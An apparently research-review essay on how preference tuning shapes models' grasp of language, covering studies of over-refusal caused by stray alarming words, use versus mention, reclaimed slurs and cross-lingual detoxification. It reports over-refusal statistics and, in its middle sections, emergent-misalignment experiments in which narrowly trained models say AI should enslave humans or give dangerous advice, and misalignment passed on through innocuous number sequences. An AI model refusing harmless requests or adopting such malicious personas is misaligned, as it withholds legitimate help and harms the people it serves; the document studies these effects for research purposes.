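Researchers took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had nothing to do with the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. The researchers also added a stray word to the end of 20 harmless requests that one model, Qwen3.5 4B, almost never refused. The ten words they had measured as most alarming raised the refusal rate by 37 points more than neutral words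 did.

In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request. Yet it could often tell that such a word did not belong. In a related test with riskier requests, Zhang and colleagues asked the model in a separate conversation which word was in the text by accident. When the word came at the end, the model reliably named it in 267 of 321 requests, but in those 267 the word still raised the refusal rate by 33 percentage points.

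These results favour the wording hypothesis, though the model was responding to more than spelling. The words that raised refusals most were sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes. Zhang and colleagues could predict a word's effect fairly well from the list of numbers with which the model first encodes it, with a correlation of 0.78 across 71,583 words. Words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. While the model was reading an alarming word, most of the change in its internal state was specific to that word, but just before the reply began, the changes were much more similar across words. The model seems to encode the word's meaning and then react to it without taking enough account of its role in the sentence.

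Over-refusal is also common in models that take audio input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports average over-refusal rates of 66.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 48.8 per cent for Qwen3-Omni. The rates fell in every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, so the models could make some use of written context. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that aspects of a request's style unrelated to its meaning affected safety in nearly all of the 36 models tested.

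### Quoting harmful words and using them

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models distinguish using a statement from mentioning it. Its dataset pairs hateful or false statements with replies that repeat them in order to reject them. For example, one statement calls feminism a divisive force in society, and the reply says that people believe this if they have read only what feminism's detractors say. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged about three and a half words. A model that looked only for the offending phrase would therefore confuse the reply with the statement.

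| Model | Hate speech: mention taken for use | Hate speech: use taken for mention | Misinformation: mention taken for use | Misinformation: use taken for mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct (no RLHF) | 18.0% | 14.8% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 6.8% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 3.9% |

The first two rows come close to a comparison before and after RLHF. ChatGPT mistook fewer mentions for uses than the other model did, whereas it should have mistaken more if RLHF had taught it to react to offensive phrases wherever they occurred. But it also mistook more real hate speech and misinformation for mentions, so part of the difference is just a greater tendency to answer "mention". For misinformation, the average of the two error rates also fell, from 37.2 to 28.9 per cent, which that tendency alone would not explain. For hate speech, the fall was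 within the margin of error.

This is modest evidence that RLHF left the distinction intact or sharpened it. The Instruct model was not a base model, since it had already learned to follow instructions, and the two models may have differed in other ways. All three are several years old.

When GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use, it then labelled the reply as hate speech or misinformation 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent when it recognised the mention. Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors by explaining the distinction between use and mention in the prompt. Since a short explanation improved the models' performance, they must already have had most of what they needed to draw the distinction.

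### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

Some groups have reclaimed slurs once aimed at them and now use the words with pride or affection. The same sentence can therefore be friendly from one speaker and an insult from another, so a model has to consider who is speaking. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested whether three models could judge if posts containing slurs were harmful when the author belonged to the group. Even when the prompt stated the author's identity, no model scored above 0.39 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. All three models gave their highest harm ratings to posts containing the same three slurs, which suggests that they relied partly on the word itself, regardless of context.

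Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay people or women. Members of those groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers compared the systems' verdicts with the majority's using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

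κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two judges agree on 70 per cent of posts and chance alone would give 50 per cent, κ is 0.4. The eight systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 over all the posts. For the slur aimed at Black people, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

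Chance and Chang then gave the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it became more lenient towards both kinds of post. Two other models got worse. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their classifications. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the new instructions, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why a use of the slur for Black people was *derogatory*. This shows that a model can repeat a definition but still apply it badly.

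People also disagree about these cases. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which compiled the posts, found that agreement among members of the same group was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so no model could have matched them all. The annotators also assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, but the models' basic instructions apparently didn't say this. A model's low agreement with the annotators is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the concept. Flagging every reclaimed use is stronger evidence, since a majority of annotators judged about 59 per cent of the posts to be reclaimed. But these studies included no base models, so tuning may not have caused the failures.

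### English ratings, other languages

A translated insult can keep the meaning of the original while sharing almost none of its wording. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tuned several multilingual base models with DPO on the same 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had used on GPT-2. They then gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and sampled 25 continuations of each. Before tuning, a small model called mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8 per cent of the openings. After tuning in English alone, the figure fell to 3.9 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent.

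The team traced part of the effect to 36 neurons in mGPT. These were among the 100 whose output vectors were closest to a probe for toxicity, and they were active when the model continued toxic text. Some made words on one theme, such as sex, more likely in several languages, and they also responded to toxic prompts across languages. When the researchers directly reduced the activity of all 36, average toxicity over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO also reduced their activity in every language. English training could therefore affect Chinese text because both languages already relied on the same neurons.

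That machinery existed before DPO, which is evidence that the base model had concepts shared between languages and that tuning used them. But the neurons may explain only part of the effect, as Yang and colleagues found for toxic neurons in other models.

Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. To find out why, Li and colleagues tested how well they could match a sentence to its English translation using only mGPT's internal states. The better the match for a language, the more its toxicity fell, with a correlation of 0.73. This fits the meaning hypothesis, since tuning that spreads by meaning should carry over only as far as the model represents meaning the same way in both languages. But the languages where toxicity fell most, such as Spanish and German, also share an alphabet and many related words with English, so similar wording may have helped. *Breaking mBad! Supervised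 Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that training carried over better between languages with similar scripts.

Refusal of harmful requests carries over to other languages less reliably than avoidance of toxic language. *LSR* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of training text, but by only 20 per cent in those with little. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Transfer also depends on the starting model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after safety training in widely used languages only, harmful requests on one multilingual test succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time with Gemma 2 9B and 5.9 per cent with Qwen3 8B.

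The evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the internal directions for refusal were nearly parallel in different languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that this did not hold for languages in which the model was not very safe to begin with. Similar directions also did not reliably predict similar behaviour.

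Some of these failures occur because the model does not understand the request in a rare language and so cannot recognise it as harmful. A fair test would first check that the model can explain the request correctly in that language. If the model can explain the request but still complies, tuning has tied refusal to something narrower than the request's meaning.

### From insecure code to praise for dictators

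Translation preserves the topic as well as the meaning, so a more demanding test is whether training on one topic changes behaviour on another that shares only an abstract quality with it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found such an effect by accident in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

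It also changed on subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered harmless questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the tuned GPT-4o's 20 per cent came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6 per cent over a wider set of 48.

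Control experiments help to explain the result. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so programming practice alone was not responsible. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not have it either. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class about security, and that model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention implied by the answers must have mattered. A user who asks for a working program is wronged if the code has a hidden flaw, while one who asks for a flawed example gets what he wanted.

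This is hard to explain by wording, because a line of Python that gives everyone access to a file has no words in common with praise for a dictator. But surface features affected how often the behaviour appeared. The model misbehaved more when the researchers asked it to answer as Python code. They also trained models on number sequences from an AI they had told to be evil, and these models misbehaved most when the questions had the same format as the training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work in which models seemed well behaved on general tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data.

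In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Qwen models. The more the model's internal states for a test question and the training requests overlapped before tuning, the more similarly tuning changed them. These states reflect both format and meaning, so the behaviour may spread to questions that resemble the training requests in whatever ways the model already represents.

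One experiment fits neither hypothesis well. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned, though a human reader would find nothing harmful in them. Models can evidently pick up patterns that people would not recognise as meaning or wording.

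Most of this research used supervised examples, whereas raters give comparisons and scores. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to rating-based tuning by using reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, with an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers on subjects such as health and car maintenance. The model became more broadly misaligned as training went on. Because a reward is a single number and contains no example of malicious behaviour to copy, the researchers suggested that the model already represented the broader behaviour and that the reward had only strengthened it.

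### Characters from pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which works much like Minder and colleagues' crosscoder but is applied to one model at a time. They trained the autoencoder on the model's activity as it processed ordinary pretraining text, then used it to compare versions of GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or bad code. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that were more active after this training and steered the model with each in turn.

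Ten features most strongly controlled misalignment. The researchers called the most powerful one a "toxic persona" because it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's internal state made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

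On this account, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and tuning changes which one it imitates. A simple formula describes the idea:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(character) · P(answer | request, character)

The sum runs over all the characters the model can imitate. Suppose there are only two, a helpful assistant with a probability of 99 per cent and a villain with a probability of 1 per cent. The assistant hides a flaw in 1 per cent of the programs it writes, and the villain in 50 per cent. A reader who sees one program with a hidden flaw should raise the villain's probability from 1 to about 34 per cent. If the villain answers harmless questions maliciously 60 per cent of the time and the assistant never does, about 20 per cent of the answers to such questions will now be malicious.

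The numbers are invented, and a network may not calculate this way, but the formula also accounts for the control experiment. When a teacher asks for flawed code, both characters might supply it equally often. The code is then no evidence for the villain, so the villain's probability stays at 1 per cent.

### A new role or a new concept

If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment does not change what the model understands. Tuning changes only P(character), the probability that the model plays a given character. How each character would respond to a request, including what it knows about poisons, insults or Germans, stays the same. A villain who gives dangerous medical advice on purpose needs to know which advice is dangerous. The broad spread of bad behaviour would then show that the base model already had a concept of wrongdoing general enough to cover code and politics.

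The speed of recovery supports this reading. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples almost eliminated the malicious answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although some other bad behaviours did not return fully to their original level. A few programs with no content about dictators or crime could hardly have restored a concept that the model had lost. Orgad and colleagues identified weights that different kinds of harmful output share, which would also help to explain why one kind of training affects so many subjects.

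However, rapid recovery may not be a general rule. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model, which then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result mainly weakens the argument from recovery.

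Nadaf tested more directly whether the characters exist before the harmful training. He gave the same Qwen model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, so any difference in the model's internal states had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones. When Nadaf removed this shared part from the internal states throughout training on harmful advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared part to a model without harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

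These effects are strong, but removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. It may have escaped misalignment because the harmful training no longer worked. The control on intention also failed in Nadaf's own models. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the same code presented as educational. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first adjustment to the weights. Part of the reason may be that, as Orgad and colleagues report, insecure code causes emergent misalignment in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families only in versions specialised for programming.

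A single bad character also cannot explain every case. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. This could mean that there are several bad characters, and Wang and colleagues found that different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. But Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as an open question. A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that the broad change may be easier for the training algorithm to find than the narrow one.

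Harmful training might also damage the model's abilities. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training, besides favouring bad characters, breaks down the model's representation of characters. The model might then become worse at working out what a particular speaker meant, which it would need to do to judge a reclaimed slur. Researchers could distinguish this from a change of role by asking the misaligned model to classify and explain insults, or to predict what a kind and a cruel speaker would each say. A model that had only changed roles should do this as well as it did before the harmful training.

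Tuning for harmlessness might likewise work by making a polite and careful character more likely. That would explain why a model tuned in English also becomes less abusive in Chinese, since a polite character would be polite in both. It explains over-refusal less well, because a careful person who understands computers would explain how to kill a process, and wouldn't refuse a harmless request because someone added a stray word to the end. Unless the model learned a character with these habits in pretraining, tuning must also have tied refusal to particular words, even in models that can tell when those words are irrelevant.

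## Can ratings reward a correct understanding of language?

In the forum exchange about Wittgenstein and raters, one participant asked for two completions of the same prompt, one that deserves a reward for understanding language correctly and one that deserves a penalty for misunderstanding it. The prompt could not be about language, because such a prompt would probably only teach a model what to say about language.

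It is possible to write such pairs.

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did French soldiers write home about in 1916? | Mud, food and lice. Many also accused "the Boches" of cruelty. | Mud, food and lice, and also the cruelty of the Boches. |
| My train leaves in an hour and I've left my insulin at home. Save my life and tell me what to do. | Asks when the next dose is due and explains how to get an emergency supply. | Lists some later trains and tells the user not to panic. |
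| The theatre bans weapons. Can I bring my knitting? | Phone first. Needles aren't normally weapons, but some theatres ban anything sharp. | Phone first. A weapon is anything that can injure someone, so needles are weapons. |

In the first pair, the rater has to notice who is accusing the Germans. The better answer reports the soldiers' accusation, while the worse one repeats it in the chatbot's own voice. A rater who objected to every appearance of the slur would mark both down. In the second pair, the rater needs some medical knowledge to see that "save my life" may be literal. The phrase usually means "do me a favour", but going without insulin can kill someone with diabetes. The third pair is the hardest because both answers give the same sensible advice. A rater has to apply the definition to something else to see the mistake, such as an umbrella, which the definition would also class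 as a weapon.

Raters can do this without having read Wittgenstein, but they need time and a reason to look past the advice to the thinking behind it. Even when they choose well, the model may not learn what they intended. A model rewarded for the first answer about the soldiers might learn to report other people's insults without endorsing them, or it might only learn to put quotation marks around "Boche". To distinguish the two, raters would need more pairs, including one in which a reply uses the quotation marks but still endorses the insult.

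### What raters are told and how far they agree

Some raters have been told to look for this kind of understanding. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to produce and compare answers for InstructGPT. For the final evaluations, the team told raters that a helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly, does not assume that "football" means the American game, and asks for clarification if a request is too confusing. The team also told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks, although it had told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting the training data.

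Ouyang and colleagues also asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These are easier to answer but measure harm less directly, since an accurate account of a battle contains violent content without necessarily being harmful.

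The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 per cent. A second group, who had produced none of the data, agreed on 77.3 per cent. An earlier paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), reported 72 per cent agreement between raters. Using the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

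A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that each judge independently picks it with probability p. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72 per cent then means that p is about 0.83. The majority of three such raters would be right about 92 per cent of the time and would agree with a researcher as reliable as any one of them 78 per cent of the time, close to the 77 per cent that Stiennon and colleagues found. So the disagreements look much like random mistakes in applying a shared standard, though other explanations could fit the same numbers.

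A shared standard can still be mistaken, as it would be if every rater took "save my life" for a figure of speech.

### What the choices reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to find what raters reward without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, subtracted one reply's list from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This produced up to 32 features for each of seven datasets. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much the feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

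| Source of the ratings | Feature of a reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
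| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment, with replies written to reflect diverse values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The pattern in the first row works against the better answer in the insulin example, which begins with a question. The second and fourth rows conflict, so a developer who mixes these datasets will both reward and penalise refusal.

The last row is a real example of choices that support two different lessons. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and Movva and colleagues think they rejected the replies because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. A person would learn from these choices that answers should stick to the subject, but a reward model might learn to mark down sustainability even in an answer about recycling.

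Ratings can also only teach a model about ways in which the two replies differ. If neither reply quotes "Boche", choosing between them can't reward quoting it properly. Models usually write the replies, so once tuning has made a model reluctant to write the word, raters will see few pairs that could teach the model when quoting it is acceptable.

Raters' taste for good formatting can outweigh their attention to meaning. Suppose that an answer with a misread word is better formatted than its rival, and that raters who miss the mistake choose it 60 per cent of the time, about what the LMArena figure would suggest. If a share s of raters notice the mistake and choose the correct answer, then

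share choosing the correct answer = s + 0.4 · (1 − s)

If one rater in ten notices the misreading, the correct answer gets 46 per cent of the votes and loses, so training would favour the misreading. The correct answer wins only if more than one rater in six notices.

It is unclear how often raters notice such mistakes. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and so few features per dataset would be unlikely to include one for a misunderstood word. Their results show that raters reward format, tone and directness, but don't show how much raters also reward understanding.

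### Whose sense of an insult

Judgements of offensiveness vary with who is judging. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Each post had six ratings, three of them from members of the group it was about. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Non-members called posts toxic more often overall, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

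Raters' beliefs matter as well as their identity. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists a dataset that records raters' racial attitudes, conservatism and beliefs about free speech, so that researchers can compare these with the ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) cites an earlier finding that even mildly religious raters were more likely to give high toxicity scores. It adds that high scores from raters for whom religion was important corresponded least to what the whole crowd considered severe.

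Raters who disagree about an insult may still understand it equally well. Two people can both know what "Boche" accused Germans of but disagree about whether a joke using it is acceptable. In other cases one rater knows less, such as how a group uses a slur it has reclaimed. Disagreement can also come from missing context. When Suvarna and colleagues put the posts into invented conversations, many verdicts changed, but disagreement between a group's members and non-members fell only for posts about Asian and Black people and rose for posts about the other groups.

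If a developer pools the ratings, the reward model learns to predict the typical rater's reaction, whatever produced it.

### What the reward model brings with it

The reward model does not start from nothing, however. Developers usually make it from a language model, replacing the final layer with a new one that produces a single number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the model's internal state after it has read request x and reply y, and w is a new list of weights. Training adjusts w and usually the earlier layers too. If h already differs between a quoted insult and a direct one, a few comparisons may be enough to make that difference affect the reward. The reward model could then apply the distinction to thousands of replies, even though no rater had recorded it. The reward model can therefore add conceptual distinctions to the training that are missing from the ratings.

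There is good evidence that reward models inherit something from the models they are built on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two of these models using the same ratings, but the one based on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "love", while the one based on Meta's Llama preferred "freedom".

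*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced this difference to pretraining. The researchers used 54 versions of the question and standard lists of words about personal achievement and about relationships. Llama favoured the achievement words and Gemma the relationship words, and the same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any tuning. The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained between each model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. The core dataset of Bai and colleagues held about 86,000 comparisons.

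These experiments measured which words a model prefers, and a model can prefer "freedom" to "love" without misunderstanding either. But the reward model inherited its preferences through the base model's internal states, which also encode whatever the base model learned about insults, quotation and danger. Reward models therefore probably inherit at least some of those concepts too.

Ratings don't always improve this inheritance. One of the Llama-based reward models of 2025 scored about 128,000 tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and it gave a term for gay people the second-lowest score, below "jihadists". The oddness of a group's name as an answer doesn't explain this, because many other odd answers scored higher. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that the names of minorities turn up disproportionately in replies that raters reject. If they are right, raters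 objected to insults and the reward model learned to penalise mentions of the people insulted.

### Adding reasons

One way to reduce such confusion is to tell the model why an answer is better. Reasons seem to help human judges. The researchers who worked with Stiennon agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Some may have deferred to their colleagues, but the discussions also let each person learn which features of the summary the others were judging.

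Developers now train models on written reasons as well as ratings. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns the text of the company's safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. OpenAI reported that its models became harder to misuse and refused fewer harmless requests, but it was assessing its own products. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on explanation, but keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. A reason can in principle apply to cases that a rule's wording misses. A model told that slurs are harmful because they demean people has a reason to treat the historian's quotation and the neighbour's shout differently, whereas the rule "never write slurs" forbids both.

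Researchers could test whether models use reasons in this way by training two copies of a model on the same examples, giving the reasons to only one, and testing both on cases unlike the examples. Liu, Jiang and colleagues ran the first half of this experiment in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025). They trained a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to judge everyday situations, such as reminding a colleague who crashed into your car to pay for the repair. One version gave its judgement immediately. Others first named the moral principle at stake ("fairness") or wrote a rule of thumb ("If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs"). The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the words of a judgement overlap with those of a reference answer.

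| What the model produced before its judgement | Social Chemistry dataset | Moral Integrity dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| The moral principle | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| A rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.306 |

Naming the principle helped on both datasets, but giving the rule of thumb, which is closer to what we ordinarily call a reason, helped on only one. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules made the second dataset harder to learn because they were much longer than the judgements. The test situations came from the same collections as the training ones, so the gains don't show that reasons carry over to unfamiliar cases. Word overlap is also a crude measure of whether a judgement is sound.

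Another of their experiments suggests why models have difficulty applying what they learn to new situations. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller model, to sort situations by moral principle. Adding training examples, up to 210,000, did not improve its accuracy on new situations in one dataset and improved it only slightly in the other. On a comparison task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, accuracy kept rising towards 100 per cent. Situations that share a principle may have little else in common. Their data labels both throwing a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke cannabis as subverting authority. Many people would object to the first because it is cruel, so questionable labels may partly explain the failure.

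### What the approval depends on

A learner who is told why an answer was approved knows which of its features matter. People often have to work this out for themselves, because others may show disapproval only by going quiet or walking away. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have what they call normative competence, the ability to discern a community's norms from interaction alone.

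In one experiment, a small Gemma model joined two other AI agents to answer difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a certain rule, and nobody told the newcomer the rule. The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules that a model could hardly have learned in pretraining, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A newcomer that broke the rule received only the words "No response." Most newcomers that had only a record of the last ten debates failed to learn the rule, even when they used Claude Sonnet. They did much better with an added component that analyzed the others' messages and rewrote the newcomer's to match.

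The researchers then gave individual agents habits unrelated to the rule. The newcomers copied these habits too, and those that followed the rule best also copied them the most. In one case the rule required a particular symbol, but the version the component inferred also required every reply to contain a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

Copying everything is a reasonable precaution for a newcomer who can't tell which customs matter, and people do it abroad. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting replies to 200 words and introducing long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Earlier research had found that children copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback. The models mostly kept copying. Even for the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and success in following the rule both fell by more than half.

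These agents learned from examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights. Rating-based tuning supplies many thousands of comparisons, including some where the habit and the rule lead to different answers, so it may teach the difference better. But the model still faces a similar task. Raters on LMArena reward headings and bold type along with whatever else they like about an answer, and the model has to separate the qualities they were judging from the features that happened to accompany them.

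To do this, the model needs more than a list of approved outputs. It must also predict whether the raters would still have approved if one feature had been different. Raters should still approve the answer about the soldiers if it drops the quotation marks and says that many soldiers accused the Germans, whom they called Boches, of cruelty. They should stop approving if the chatbot adds that the soldiers were right about Germans. A model that predicts both reactions has learned more than a habit of using quotation marks.

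### If people use words differently

The forum participant who asked for examples also doubted that all people use language the same way. If they don't, there may be no single correct understanding for ratings to reward.

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) develops a version of this doubt. On their theory, a concept such as fairness consists of all the connections people have made between it and other things, including conflicting ones. A base model trained on enough representative text learns these conflicts too, and so already grasps morality "in concept". If such a model answered that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, Pock and colleagues would not immediately correct it, because the answer may reflect a moral outlook that some people hold. They conclude that tuning towards approved values is limited at best and may be counterproductive.

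This is a good reason not to treat one group's usage as the meaning of a word. "Football" refers to different games in Manchester and Chicago, and InstructGPT's raters had instructions to allow for that. But variation does not make every use correct. Nobody who uses the word "weapon" applies it to everything that can injure, so a theatre that bans weapons still admits umbrellas and walking sticks. The Frenchman who called a Dane a Boche misused the word even by the standards of bigots, who use it for Germans.

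People's preferences differ only within limits. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a small set of shared preferences accounts for much of what raters choose, and that the set holds across topics. In Movva and colleagues' study, raters differed most over whether a reply used paragraphs or bullet points, which has little to do with understanding words. But raters can agree on what makes a good answer and still disagree about what a word means, and a shared preference for direct answers could even encourage a model to hide that a word is disputed.

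When usage varies, a competent answer can describe the variation, but a single score represents it badly. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one of two readings of a word, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it about 0.4 higher than the other. The gap is the same whether the raters were all slightly unsure or belonged to two communities, each certain of its own usage. Training would reward an answer that explains the division only if developers showed raters such an answer and the raters preferred it to a shorter one that takes a side.
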